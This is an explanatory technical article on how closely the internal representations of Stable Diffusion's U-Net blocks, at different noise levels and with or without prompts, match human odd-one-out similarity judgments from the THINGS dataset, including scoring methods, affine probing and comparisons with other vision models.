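# Human alignment of intermediate representations in image diffusion models, by U-Net layer and noise level

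## How an image diffusion model works and what is read from inside it

An image diffusion model is a neural network that makes pictures by removing noise. Engineers add random noise to existing images and train the network to remove it. The trained network can then start from noise alone and produce a new picture in many small steps. Much of the research on the insides of diffusion models uses Stable Diffusion, a family of text-to-image diffusion models whose weights anyone can download.

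As the network runs, it produces large arrays of numbers called activations. The activations for one image at one stage of the network form a representation of that image, and researchers can calculate how similar the representations of two images are. Human alignment is the degree to which these similarities agree with people's judgments of which objects are alike. "Alignment" here does not refer to safety, obedience or whether a picture matches its prompt. Linhardt, Morik and colleagues (2024), in *An Analysis of Human Alignment of Latent Diffusion Models*, measured human alignment for Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion 2.1 and Stable Diffusion Turbo, a variant that needs fewer steps to generate an image.

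A diffusion model represents the same picture differently at each stage of the network and at each noise level, so a claim about its representation means little unless it specifies both.

### Adding noise and removing it

Adding noise involves no learning. Take a clean image z_0, draw an array e of Gaussian noise of the same size, and mix the two:

```
z_t = sqrt(a_t) * z_0 + sqrt(1 - a_t) * e
```

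Here t is the number of the noising step, usually out of 1,000, and a_t is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks as t grows, according to a schedule fixed in advance. Some papers write a_t as alpha, others as alpha with a bar. If a_t is 0.25, the image is multiplied by 0.5 and the noise by about 0.87, and the two are added. The formula gives the noised image for any t directly, without computing the earlier steps.

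For training, the computer picks an image, a random t and a random e, and gives the network z_t together with t. The network has to predict e. Its loss, in the form that Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, use, is the average squared error:

```
L = E || e - e_theta(z_t, t) ||^2
```

where e_theta is the network's prediction. Predicting the noise amounts to predicting the image, since one can solve the mixing formula for z_0 once e is known. Stable Diffusion 2.1 also uses a variant called the v-objective, whose target combines the noise and the clean image. Neither loss contains any human judgment of which objects resemble each other. Whatever human alignment the network has is a by-product of denoising, and of the captions that came with the training images.

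Generation reverses this process, starting from pure noise. The network estimates the noise in the image, a sampling rule removes part of the estimated noise, and the slightly cleaner image goes back into the network. According to Rombach and colleagues, this usually takes 25 to 1,000 passes.

*FoMo* (Lew, Jung and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier findings by Choi and colleagues that the model recovers only coarse properties, such as the distribution of colours, at high noise, recovers object structure and texture at intermediate noise, and fills in detail too fine for people to notice at low noise. This is one reason to expect human alignment to depend on the noise level.

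### Noising a latent instead of pixels

Stable Diffusion is a latent diffusion model, which means it adds and removes noise in a compressed version of the image rather than in its pixels. Most of the bits in a digital image encode detail that viewers do not perceive, and Rombach and colleagues wanted to stop using computation on it. They first trained a separate autoencoder, in which an encoder network compresses an image into a small array, called the latent, and a decoder network turns the latent back into an image. The decoder runs only once, after denoising is finished. In the formula above, z_0 is the latent of the clean image.

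Stable Diffusion 2.1's encoder divides an image's height and width by 8 and produces four channels, meaning four numbers per position, according to Stability AI's model card, *stabilityai stable diffusion 2 1*. A 512 × 512 pixel colour image (786,432 numbers) becomes a 64 × 64 × 4 latent (16,384 numbers).

The compression seems to contribute little of the knowledge about objects. In *Emergent Correspondence from Image Diffusion*, Tang, Jia and colleagues (2023) used activations from inside the denoising network to match points between photographs, such as one cat's eye with another's. The autoencoder's encoder did worse by an order of magnitude on the same benchmarks.

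### One image through the U-Net

The denoising network in these models is a U-Net, which returns an output of the same size as its input (Hugging Face, *UNet2DConditionModel* documentation). It has an encoder that shrinks the array in stages, a bottleneck, and a decoder that enlarges it again. Stable Diffusion's U-Net has nine blocks, and data passes through them in order from Down 0 to Down 3, then Mid, then Up 0 to Up 3.

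The table gives the sizes for a 512 × 512 image in Stable Diffusion 1.5. The channel counts come from the configuration file for the model's first version, hosted on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The resolutions and attention counts fit the description of version 1.4 in *P+* (Voynov, Chu and colleagues, 2023).

| Block | Grid it works on | Grid it passes on | Channels | Cross-attention layers |
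|---|---|---|---|---|
| Down 0 | 64 × 64 | 32 × 32 | 320 | 2 |
| Down 1 | 32 × 32 | 16 × 16 | 640 | 2 |
| Down 2 | 16 × 16 | 8 × 8 | 1,280 | 2 |
| Down 3 | 8 × 8 | 8 × 8 | 1,280 | none |
| Mid | 8 × 8 | 8 × 8 | 1,280 | 1 |
| Up 0 | 8 × 8 | 16 × 16 | 1,280 | none |
| Up 1 | 16 × 16 | 32 × 32 | 1,280 | 3 |
| Up 2 | 32 × 32 | 64 × 64 | 640 | 3 |
| Up 3 | 64 × 64 | 64 × 64 | 320 | 3 |

There are two grid columns because blocks that resize the grid do so as their last step, as *HiDiffusion* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes. Down 0 works on a 64 × 64 grid and then halves each side, so a recording made after the block has 32 × 32 positions. Down 3 and Up 3 do not resize the grid. Before Down 0, a convolution turns the latent's four channels into 320, and after Up 3 another convolution turns 320 channels back into four, which are the network's prediction.

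"Bottleneck" is a slightly misleading name for Mid. Its spatial resolution is low, with only 64 grid positions, but each position has 1,280 channels. That makes 81,920 numbers, five times as many as in the input latent.

Skip connections let information bypass the Mid block by carrying activations from each level of the encoder directly to the decoder. *SD-Acc* (2025) describes how the network appends them there as extra channels to the data coming up from below. An Up block therefore works on both deeply processed activations and activations that left the encoder early. When comparing blocks, one cannot assume that a property found in Up 1 came through Mid.

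The blocks contain two main kinds of layer. Residual layers, the first kind, apply small convolutions, which combine neighbouring positions, and add the result to their input. They also receive the step number t, which a formula converts into a vector. Each residual layer adds a version of this vector to its activations, as *A Closer Look at Parameter-Efficient Tuning in Diffusion Models* (2023) describes. Changing t therefore alters the representation through both the noise in the latent and the added vector.

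Attention layers move information over longer distances. In self-attention, each position in the image draws on all the others. In cross-attention, each position draws on the prompt, and this is how text conditioning works. The prompt first goes through a text encoder, which turns it into a sequence of vectors, one per token (a word or piece of a word). Stable Diffusion 1.5 takes its text encoder from CLIP, a pair of networks trained to give an image and its caption similar encodings; version 2.1 uses OpenCLIP, an open counterpart. Each cross-attention layer then computes

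```
Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(Q K^T / sqrt(d)) V
```

The queries Q come from the image positions, the keys K and values V come from the text vectors, and d is a scaling constant. A position whose query matches the key of the token "cat" receives more of that token's value. Normally, all sixteen cross-attention layers get the same encoded prompt.

Down 3 and Up 0 have no self-attention or cross-attention layers, but the text still influences them. Data reaching Down 3 has already passed through six cross-attention layers, and Up 0 takes its input from Mid, which also has one.

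Papers number these parts differently, so a reader needs the paper's own diagram to tell which part a label like "Block 4" refers to. Loos and Linhardt (2025), in *Latent Diffusion U-Net Representations Contain Positional Embeddings and Anomalies*, use the same order as the table, with dn0 for Down 0. Zhang and colleagues count from the outside in, so their Up Block 4 is Up 0 and their Up Block 1 is Up 3. *Unsupervised Semantic Correspondence Using Stable Diffusion* (2023) gives the U-Net 16 layers, with six going down, one in the middle and nine going up. Those numbers match the cross-attention layers alone, which leaves out Down 3 and Up 0. *SD-Acc* divides the U-Net more finely and treats each down-sampling operation as a separate block. Tang and colleagues use the four Up blocks for most of their work, but in one analysis they split them into 15 layers, with Up 1 ending at layer 7 (counting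 from 0). They also test an older model, ADM, whose decoder has 18 "blocks" under a different definition.

### Recording a representation of a real image

To find out how the network represents a given photograph, researchers borrow the first half of the training procedure. The version that Linhardt and colleagues follow goes like this:

1. Encode the photograph into a latent z_0.
2. Choose a step t, draw random noise, and mix the two into z_t.
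3. Run the U-Net once on z_t and t, with or without a descriptive prompt.
4. Save the activations after each block.
5. Average each channel over all positions in the grid.

The network's output, its estimate of the noise, is not used. For Up 1, the last step averages a 32 × 32 grid into a single vector of 1,280 numbers, which loses the information about where things are. Averaging is one of several options, and Tang and colleagues instead keep the whole grid because they need to match one position with another.

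Researchers add noise to a photograph before analysing it because the U-Net was trained on noisy inputs. The noise makes the result slightly random, so Tang and colleagues average the activations from eight draws of noise. With a single draw, the share of points their method matched correctly on one benchmark fell from 59.5% to 57.9%, so the choice of draw matters little. They also tried running the generation process backwards to find a noisy latent that would lead to the photograph, which gave similar results but was several times slower.

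Researchers who want a representation of the image alone usually supply an empty prompt, as Loos and Linhardt do. The cross-attention layers still run, but they have no description to use.

A second way to get activations is to record them while the model generates an image from a prompt. Braunstein, Toneva and Ilg (2025), in *CLIP is All You Need for Human-like Semantic Representations in Stable Diffusion*, gave Stable Diffusion single nouns such as "bear", ran 50 denoising iterations, and saved the activations at the U-Net's bottleneck and output after each one. This procedure uses no photograph, and the latent is pure noise in the first iteration, so anything the activations hold about bears must have come from the text. When the input is a real photograph at the same noise level with an empty prompt, that information can come only from the traces of the photograph. Scores from the two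 procedures can therefore differ for reasons that have little to do with the block or the noise level, and it would be a mistake to plot them on one axis.

### Which end the clock starts from

The noise level of a latent is the percentage of all noising steps it has gone through, so 0% is clean and 100% is nearly pure noise. Papers that count t from clean to noisy need only a division:

```
noise level = 100% * t / T
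```

With T = 1,000, Loos and Linhardt use t = 50, which is 5% of T. Tang and colleagues use t = 261, about 26% of T, to match object parts.

Papers about generation tend to count denoising steps, which start at the noisy end. After k of S evenly spaced steps,

```
noise level = 100% * (1 - k / S)
```

After 10 of the 50 iterations that Braunstein and colleagues run, the latent's noise level is still about 80%. The word "early" causes the most confusion, because an early step of generation is a late step of noising. Both directions can appear in a single paper. Lew and colleagues write t = 1 for pure noise, but they number their steps s from 0, starting at the noisy end.

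The percentage is a share of the steps, and the amount of noise it corresponds to depends on the schedule. Linhardt and colleagues show what the levels look like for Stable Diffusion 2.1 by having the network restore an image in a single pass. The restored image remains good up to 60% but is barely identifiable from 80% on.

Comparisons with some newer models need more care. Lew and colleagues work with FLUX, which mixes image and noise along a straight line, x_t = (1 − t) x_0 + t e. Inputs to the two kinds of model are equally noisy when their ratios of image to noise match, which means sqrt(a_t / (1 − a_t)) = (1 − t) / t. A Stable Diffusion latent with a_t = 0.25 corresponds to t ≈ 0.63 in FLUX, whatever its step number.

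U-Net block names do not apply to every newer model. Later members of the Stable Diffusion family replace the U-Net with a transformer, which cuts the latent into patches. *Diffusion Trajectory Modeling for Semantic Correspondence* (2026) describes this type of network as passing the patches through a plain sequence of blocks. A diffusion transformer is not divided into an encoder, bottleneck and decoder. Researchers can still record activations at block k and noise level t, but there is no Mid or Up 1 block to compare them with.

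## How agreement with human similarity judgments is measured

The recording procedure turns each photograph into one vector per block. To test whether these vectors are similar when people find the objects similar, researchers need human judgments about the same photographs. Linhardt and colleagues use THINGS, a database of photographs covering 1,854 kinds of object, which comes with a large collection of human similarity judgments.

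### The odd-one-out task

Hebart, Contier and colleagues collected the judgments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks (*THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets*, 2023). Workers saw three photographs side by side and clicked on the odd one out. They were told to focus on the object but could decide for themselves what "odd" meant. The typical answer took just under three seconds. The team discarded about 15% of the answers, from workers who clicked too fast, answered too repetitively or kept changing their stated age. This left 4.7 million answers from 12,340 people.

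There are 1.06 billion ways to pick three objects out of 1,854, so the answers cover less than half a percent of the possible triplets. They still include every pair of objects, about eight times on average.

People who rate similarity from, say, 1 to 7 use the scale differently. The odd-one-out task avoids this problem, but it has no correct answer. *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) gives "cat, dog, candelabra" as a triplet with an obvious odd one out and "knife, table, candelabra" as an ambiguous one.

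### Scoring a triplet

For the model, researchers calculate the cosine similarity of each pair of images:

```
S_ab = (r_a · r_b) / (|r_a| |r_b|)
```

Here r_a is the representation of image a and |r_a| is its length. The result is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The most similar pair belongs together, and the remaining image is the model's odd one out. Odd-one-out accuracy is the share of triplets in which this image is the one the person clicked:

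```
accuracy = (1 / |T|) * sum over {i, j, k} in T of 1[S_ij > S_ik and S_ij > S_jk]
```

T is the set of triplets, i and j are the two images the person left together, and 1[...] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the representations from some block give these similarities:

- knife and table: 0.62
- knife and candelabra: 0.58
- table and candelabra: 0.66

Table and candelabra are the closest pair, so the model's odd one out is the knife. The triplet scores 1 if the participant also clicked the knife and 0 otherwise. Raising 0.66 to 0.95 would not change the score, because only the order of the three similarities matters. This makes it easier to compare blocks, whose cosine similarities may fall in quite different ranges.

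The method measures zero-shot alignment because nothing in it is fitted to human data. Muttenthaler and colleagues also tried the dot product, which takes vector length into account, but cosine similarity nearly always did as well or better.

### Chance and the ceiling

Random guessing gives an accuracy of 33.3%. The upper limit is well below 100% because people give different answers to the same triplet, and a model can't match them all. To estimate this limit, Hebart's team had earlier collected 25 answers to each of 1,000 triplets. The best possible strategy is to always give the most common answer, which has an estimated accuracy of 67.22% ± 1.04 points.

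A raw score therefore looks worse than it is if the reader has 100% in mind, and better than it is if the reader forgets about chance. It helps to rescale it:

```
rescaled score = (accuracy - 33.33) / (67.22 - 33.33)
```

Stable Diffusion 1.5 reaches 45.31% accuracy at its best block without a text prompt. This is 11.98 points above chance, while the ceiling is 33.89 points above chance, so the model gets about 35% of the way from chance to the ceiling. *Similarity-based representation factorization for revealing interpretable dimensions in representational data* (2026) applies the same kind of correction to a model fitted directly to the human answers. That model's accuracy is 63.97%, or 89.23% of the ceiling after correction.

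The ceiling is an estimate, and Hebart and colleagues later obtained values between 67.67% and 68.91% from three sets of repeated triplets. With the highest of these, 45.31% would be 34% of the way from chance to the ceiling instead of 35%, so the choice of ceiling hardly matters when comparing blocks.

Some participants also saw the same triplet twice, and the ceiling for these repeats was 86.34%. The repeat came only 16 to 20 trials later, so memory may have inflated the figure. Even so, much of the gap between 67% and 100% seems to come from stable differences between people, which a single set of similarities cannot capture.

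With millions of triplets, the random error in a zero-shot score is only a few hundredths of a percentage point. A bigger limitation is that the behavioural data use one photograph per object, so a block's score partly depends on which photograph was chosen.

### Affine probing

A block can have a low zero-shot score even if it contains the relevant information. For example, if a block had 50 channels that separate animals from tools, the distinction people care about, and 1,000 that respond to background texture, the texture channels would dominate the cosine similarity.

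Affine probing tests for this by learning a transformation of the representation, r' = W r + b, where W is a square matrix of weights and b is an offset. The similarities of the transformed representations go through a softmax, which turns them into probabilities for the three pairs:

```
p(i, j) = exp(S_ij) / (exp(S_ij) + exp(S_ik) + exp(S_jk))
```

The similarities in the example above become probabilities of about 33%, 32% and 35%. The model still picks the knife, but only just. Training adjusts W and b to make the human choices more probable, by minimising

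```
loss = -(average of log p(pair the person left together)) + lambda * ||W||^2
```

The last term, lambda times the sum of the squared entries of W, penalizes large weights, which would let the transformation fit quirks of the training triplets. Linhardt and colleagues try six values of lambda from 0.0001 to 10 and keep the best.

This penalty pulls W towards zero rather than towards the identity matrix, which would leave the representation unchanged. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, point out that a strong penalty of this kind can push the probed score below the zero-shot score. They instead use a penalty that pulls W towards a multiple of the identity.

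Cross-validation checks that the transformation works on objects it was not trained on. Muttenthaler and colleagues split the objects, rather than the triplets, into three parts, train on two and test on the third. If they had split the triplets, the same object could have appeared in both training and testing. Splitting by object means they have to drop every triplet that mixes training and test objects. Of the 1.46 million triplets in the smaller dataset then available, about 433,000 remained for training and 54,000 for testing.

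W is larger for blocks with more channels. A 1,280-channel representation from Up 1 of Stable Diffusion 1.5 needs about 1.6 million weights, while a 320-channel one from Up 3 needs about 100,000. Probing therefore adjusts sixteen times as many weights at Up 1 as at Up 3. Zero-shot scoring avoids this difference.

### The VICE dimensions

Researchers cannot tell from an accuracy score which properties of objects a block represents, so they use a breakdown of human similarity into separate dimensions. The relevant one here comes from *VICE* (Variational Interpretable Concept Embeddings), by Muttenthaler, McClure and colleagues (2022).

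VICE assigns each object a list of numbers, one per dimension, and adjusts the numbers until they predict the human choices, without processing the photographs. The similarity of two objects is the dot product of their lists, and the softmax above converts similarities into choice probabilities. This model of choice comes from a predecessor, SPoSE, described in *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019).

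Two constraints make the dimensions interpretable. First, no value can be negative, so a dimension can add to the similarity of two objects but cannot cancel out another dimension. Second, VICE assumes that most values are close to zero and a minority are spread over a wide range (a "spike-and-slab" prior), so each object has substantial values on only a few dimensions.

VICE also estimates the uncertainty of each object's value on each dimension, and uses it to decide how many dimensions to keep. It drops any dimension on which five or fewer objects have a value confidently above zero. Training ends when the number of remaining dimensions has stayed the same for a set period, such as 500 passes through the data. People then interpret each dimension by looking at the objects with the highest values on it and giving it a name, such as "animal" or "red".

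The resulting model predicts 63.8% of human choices in a test set, where the estimated upper bound is 67.3%. Twenty runs from different random starting points produced 44 dimensions on average, and the version used to study Stable Diffusion has 45. This number depends on the data and the method, so it is not a count of the concepts in the human mind. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions Underlying the Representational Alignment of Deep Neural Networks with Humans*, got 68 dimensions when they applied the technique to all 4.7 million answers. *Similarity-based representation factorization for revealing interpretable dimensions in representational data* reports almost the same accuracy as SPoSE with 35 dimensions instead of 66.

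Mahner and colleagues also fitted dimensions to the odd-one-out choices of an image classifier, VGG-16. The human dimensions were mostly about meaning, such as being food or being an animal. A larger share of the network's dimensions were visual or mixed visual properties with meaning. A model and a person can therefore pick the same odd one out based on different properties, and odd-one-out accuracy counts that as full agreement.

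### How other vision models score

Muttenthaler and colleagues scored dozens of vision models on the smaller THINGS dataset, and their results help in judging whether 45.31% is low. Most of the models were trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories, and the study also recorded each model's accuracy in classifying ImageNet pictures. The table gives some of the results, with the rescaled score added.

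| Model | Training | ImageNet accuracy | Zero-shot alignment | Rescaled | After probing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ImageNet labels | 56.52% | 50.47% | 51% | 53.84% |
| ResNet-50, softmax loss | ImageNet labels | 76.94% | 50.89% | 52% | 55.97% |
| ResNet-50, cosine softmax loss | ImageNet labels | 77.86% | 52.82% | 58% | 56.73% |
| ResNet-50, SimCLR | ImageNet, no labels | 69.68% | 47.28% | 41% | 56.37% |
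| ResNet-50, Barlow Twins | ImageNet, no labels | 71.80% | 42.44% | 27% | 50.50% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | Images with captions | 83.90% | 46.71% | 39% | 60.64% |
| ViT-G/14 | About 3 billion labelled images | 89.01% | 53.94% | 61% | 61.18% |

Across all models, ImageNet accuracy had almost no correlation with zero-shot human alignment (0.099). The correlation was 0.70 on artificial triplets that had a correct answer, with two images from one broad category and one from another. The triplet format therefore seems to be fine, and human similarity judgments are a different target from category labels.

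Architecture and model size also had no consistent effect on agreement with human judgments, but the training objective did. Two versions of ResNet-50 had nearly the same ImageNet accuracy (77.63% and 77.86%), but the one trained with label smoothing, which softens the target labels, scored 45.78% on THINGS, while the one trained with a cosine softmax loss scored 52.82%. Among models trained without labels, SimCLR and MoCo-v2, which learn by contrasting matching images with non-matching ones, beat Barlow Twins and other methods that use only matching images, although those methods did better on ImageNet.

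The effect of training data is clearest after probing, when all the models trained on captioned images, along with ViT-G/14, reach 60% to 61.5%, several points above any model trained on ImageNet alone. Before probing, the results are mixed, and CLIP ViT-L/14 scores below AlexNet, a far weaker classifier. The transformations used in probing improve agreement on THINGS and also on two other datasets, in which people arranged images on a screen by similarity. Food and animals are easy to recover from the models, but sports equipment and royal objects remain difficult.

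The models in these comparisons differ in many ways at once because other groups had already trained them. The ResNet-50 comparison is the cleanest because it holds the architecture fixed. It gives some reason to think that a denoising objective could itself affect alignment, regardless of network size or the number of training images.

Which layer is most aligned can depend on whether one uses probing, and the most aligned layer need not be the most useful. In the study's classifiers trained with the ordinary softmax loss, the final layer, which holds the category scores, had higher zero-shot alignment than the layer before it. After probing, the order nearly always flipped. The earlier layer was also the better starting point for training new classifiers on 12 other datasets.

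### Fitting to human choices makes models harder to tell apart

Avitan and Golan tested whether probed accuracy can identify the correct model when that model is known. They fitted 20 vision models to the THINGS answers, each with a full matrix W. They then used one fitted model to generate artificial answers with as much random variation as people show, and refitted all 20 models, including that one, to the artificial answers from scratch. If the method works, the model that generated the answers should have the highest probed accuracy.

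The model that generated the data often did not win. It won less than 20% of the time with a few thousand training triplets, less than half the time with 100,000, and less than 80% of the time even with 4.2 million. A ResNet-50 version of CLIP kept winning on data that other models had generated. Models were especially hard to identify as the source when probing had changed their representations a lot.

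Less flexible fitting made the source easier to find, but the models then predicted real human answers less accurately. Reducing every model to 500 features, so that W always had the same size, did not help. Cutting a U-Net's Up 1 and Up 3 to equal width would therefore probably not be enough to make their probed scores comparable.

The simulations used the final layers of separate networks, so the 80% figure does not apply to nine blocks of one network. The same problem plausibly occurs there, and skip connections might make it worse by giving blocks some of the same information. A small lead for one block after probing is weak evidence that its representation is more human-like, but better evidence for the narrower claim that a linear transformation can extract more of what predicts human choices from that block. For ranking blocks, zero-shot scores deserve more weight than probed scores,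 and a zero-shot ranking that still holds after probing deserves the most.

### Human similarity depends on context

Cosine similarity gives each pair of images one fixed value, but people's judgments of a pair depend on the alternatives. In *Core dimensions of human material perception*, participants judged chrome to be similar to moonstone when the alternative was paper, but not when it was tin.

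In *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*, Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026) measured how much context matters. They used a dataset in which people saw a central image surrounded by eight others and chose the two most similar to it. They rearranged the answers into triplets, with the central image as context. In one triplet of a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart, a model with fixed similarities groups the two vehicles and picks the dog as the odd one out. With a deer as the context, people picked the canoe, since the other two pictures contain animals.

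The alternative model uses the context image to reweight the features before comparing the other three images. This improved odd-one-out accuracy for all six networks tested, by up to 15% over a model without context.

The loss is probably smaller for THINGS, because the task has no separate context image and only the third object can shift the comparison. VICE also uses fixed similarities, and its accuracy is within 3.5 points of the best that any model could reach, with or without context. The loss is therefore at most 3.5 points, so context can explain only a small part of the gap between 45.31% and the ceiling.

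The choice of objects to compare may affect the ranking of blocks. Three objects drawn at random from the 1,854 in THINGS rarely belong to the same category, so a block's score depends mostly on how well it captures broad distinctions, such as animal against tool. To compare three dogs, people would have to rely on size, colour or shape, and a different block might agree with them best.

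## Odd-one-out results by block, noise level and text prompt

In March 2024, Linhardt and colleagues published what appears to be the first odd-one-out test of an image diffusion model's internal representations. They ran the THINGS photographs through Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2.1 and Turbo at ten noise levels from 5% to 90%, and scored all nine U-Net blocks at each level, for 90 scores per model. They then repeated the measurement with affine probing, with the object's name as a prompt, and with a machine-written caption as a prompt.

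All three models were trained on LAION-5B, a collection of more than five billion captioned images from the web. Turbo is a distilled version of Stable Diffusion 2, trained to match that model's results in fewer steps, so the study covers something closer to two models than three.

### How the best scores compare with other vision models

The table lists each diffusion model's best score without a text prompt, alongside the scores of some models that Muttenthaler and colleagues had already tested.

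| Model | Training | Zero-shot alignment | Rescaled | After probing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | ImageNet labels | 52.09% | 55% | 55.86% |
| CLIP (image encoder) | Images with captions | 47.64% | 42% | 61.07% |
| ResNet-50, SimCLR | ImageNet, no labels | 47.28% | 41% | 56.37% |
| Stable Diffusion Turbo | Images with captions | 45.47% | 36% | 55.60% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Images with captions | 45.31% | 35% | 56.29% |
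| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Images with captions | 43.29% | 29% | 54.48% |
| ViT-B/32 | ImageNet labels | 42.52% | 27% | 49.69% |

These scores are unimpressive for models that can generate images of almost any object. VGG-16, an old classifier trained only on ImageNet, scores more than six points higher than all three. The diffusion models score in the same range as networks trained on ImageNet without labels, below SimCLR and MoCo-v2 (47.85%) and above Barlow Twins (42.44%) and SwAV (42.27%). Linhardt and colleagues conclude that Stable Diffusion's abilities are not reflected in the human alignment of its representations.

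The comparison with CLIP is more informative than the one with VGG-16, because CLIP and Stable Diffusion 1.5 both learned from huge numbers of captioned images. CLIP leads by 2.3 points before probing and by 4.8 after, so a linear transformation can extract more of what predicts human choices from CLIP than from Stable Diffusion. This suggests that the training objective matters, although the two models also differ in architecture.

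At 54.48%, the probed version of Stable Diffusion 2.1 beats AlexNet and one version of ResNet-50 (53.72%) but scores below VGG-16 and SimCLR. These results don't support Linhardt and colleagues' description of it as more aligned than classifiers and self-supervised models that use only images. The comparison may also favor the diffusion models, because their transformation may have been fitted on more data. Linhardt and colleagues describe a dataset of 4.7 million answers, while the scores for the older models come from a study that had 1.46 million.

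### The profile over blocks

A single best score hides large differences within each network. At 20% noise, without a text prompt, the blocks score as follows (in per cent):

| Block | 1.5 zero-shot | 1.5 probed | 2.1 zero-shot | 2.1 probed | Turbo zero-shot | Turbo probed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Down 0 | 38.3 | 43.7 | 38.3 | 44.3 | 38.1 | 44.0 |
| Down 1 | 39.5 | 48.8 | 40.4 | 49.2 | 40.0 | 49.3 |
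| Down 2 | 43.9 | 53.1 | 42.7 | 53.8 | 45.0 | 53.5 |
| Down 3 | 44.2 | 55.1 | 39.8 | 52.8 | 40.6 | 52.9 |
| Mid | 44.3 | 54.9 | 37.9 | 52.0 | 39.5 | 52.1 |
| Up 0 | 42.6 | 54.4 | 36.3 | 49.7 | 36.7 | 50.1 |
| Up 1 | 45.3 | 56.2 | 43.2 | 54.5 | 45.4 | 54.2 |
| Up 2 | 41.2 | 53.2 | 41.2 | 52.9 | 44.8 | 53.8 |
| Up 3 | 38.9 | 45.3 | 38.4 | 44.7 | 40.5 | 46.5 |

Up 1 has the highest score in all three models and stays first at every noise level up to 30%, both before and after probing. A zero-shot ranking that still holds after probing is the most trustworthy kind, so Up 1 has the best claim to being the most human-aligned block. But its lead is sometimes tiny. In Turbo, Down 2 is 0.4 points behind and Up 2 is 0.6 points behind. Most of the VICE dimensions are also easiest to predict from Up 1, and Linhardt and colleagues note that earlier work found the middle of the decoder most useful for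 classification.

The outermost blocks, Down 0 and Up 3, do poorly in all conditions, probably because they are next to the network's input and output, where the activations have to represent fine local detail.

The three models differ in the blocks in between. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, scores barely change from Down 2 to Up 1, and Mid is just one point below the top score. In 2.1, scores fall steadily from 42.7% at Down 2 to 36.3% at Up 0, three points above chance, and then rise by almost seven points at Up 1. Turbo has the same dip. The bottleneck is not the most aligned block in any of the three models, but it is poorly aligned only in 2.1 and Turbo. Linhardt and colleagues devote the main part of their paper to 2.1, so readers could easily conclude that a weak bottleneck is typical of Stable Diffusion.

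### What noise does to the scores

Adding a little noise does almost no harm. Up 1 of Stable Diffusion 1.5 scores 45.2% at 5% noise, 45.3% at 10% and 20%, and 45.2% at 30%. After that it declines, slowly at first:

| Noise level | Up 1 in 1.5 | Up 1 in 2.1 | Up 1 in Turbo | Mid in 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45.2 | 42.8 | 45.5 | 36.4 |
| 20% | 45.3 | 43.2 | 45.4 | 37.9 |
| 40% | 44.8 | 42.3 | 44.8 | 38.6 |
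| 60% | 42.8 | 40.4 | 42.6 | 38.1 |
| 80% | 38.6 | 37.7 | 38.6 | 36.7 |
| 90% | 36.7 | 36.5 | 36.7 | 35.8 |

Linhardt and colleagues compare this decline with Stable Diffusion 2.1's single-pass restorations, which are barely identifiable from 80% noise on. The two roughly match, but the scores start to fall at a lower noise level. By 60% noise, Up 1 in 2.1 has lost more than a quarter of its margin over chance, while the restored images still look good. By 80%, it has lost more than half. This may be because a good restoration only requires the information to be somewhere in the network, while a high score requires one block's averaged activations to place similar objects close together.

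As the noise increases, the differences between blocks shrink too. At 90% noise, all nine blocks of Stable Diffusion 1.5 score between 36.1% and 37.6%, and the encoder's Down 2 and Down 3 tie for first place, ahead of Up 1. In 2.1, Down 2 draws level with Up 1 at 60% noise and passes it at 70%. In Turbo, Up 2 narrowly overtakes Up 1 at 40%. Up 1 is therefore the most aligned block only at low to moderate noise.

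In the last column of the table, Mid improves with noise before it gets worse. A natural explanation is that the network only has to remove a trace of noise from a nearly clean image and might not need its deep blocks for that, so their representations could degrade. Linhardt and colleagues raise this idea but say that it does not appear to be the case. They are right about Stable Diffusion 1.5, where Mid scores 44.1% at 5% noise and never rises above 44.3%. But between 5% and 40% noise, Mid gains 2.2 points in 2.1 and 2.4 in Turbo, which is more than Up 1 changes over the same range. The idea seems more plausible than they suggest, at least for the two models with a weak bottleneck.

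### What affine probing changes

Affine probing raises most scores considerably. At 20% noise, it raises the score of Up 1 in Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 45.3% to 56.2%, or from 35% to about 67% of the distance between chance and the ceiling. Scores decline with noise in almost exactly the same pattern with and without probing. At 60% noise, Up 1 in this model keeps 79% of its margin over chance without probing and 78% with it. At 80% noise, it keeps 44% without probing and 43% with it.

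The order of the blocks also stays similar. Up 1 scores highest, and in 2.1 and Turbo its encoder counterpart, Down 2, scores slightly below it. In 1.5, Down 3, Mid and Up 0 all score higher than Down 2.

Probing reduces the dip in 2.1. Mid is 5.3 points behind Up 1 before probing and 2.5 points behind afterwards. Probing fits the same number of weights for both blocks, so the comparison is fair. Mid apparently contains much of the relevant information, but in a form that cosine similarity doesn't capture. Probing also raises Up 0 from close to chance to 49.7%.

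Probing lowers the score in 18 of the 270 combinations of model, block and noise level. All 18 are in Down 0, Down 1 or Up 3, at 50% noise or more. Three fall below the 33.3% expected from random guessing: Down 0 in 1.5 scores 28.7% at 90% noise, and Down 0 in Turbo scores 33.0% at 80% and 30.7% at 90%.

Scores below chance here come from how ties are scored, not from the systematic disagreement with people that they would normally indicate. If two pairs share the highest similarity, the model has no clear odd one out, and Linhardt and colleagues count the triplet as wrong, whereas random guessing would get a third of such triplets right.

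It is possible to work out how common ties must be. If a share q of the triplets are ties and the model only guesses on the rest, then

```
accuracy = (1 - q) / 3
```

An accuracy of 28.7% gives a share of ties of q ≈ 14% if the model guesses on the remaining triplets. If it does better than guessing on those, the share of ties must be higher.

The penalty on large weights probably causes the many ties between cosine similarities, which are rare in ordinary representations. At high noise, Down 0's representations are of little use for predicting human choices, so the probe minimizes its loss by making the weight matrix W almost zero. Every transformed representation is then nearly equal to the offset b, and the similarities become identical to within rounding error. Linhardt and colleagues do not test this, but it would explain why the below-chance scores appear only after probing.

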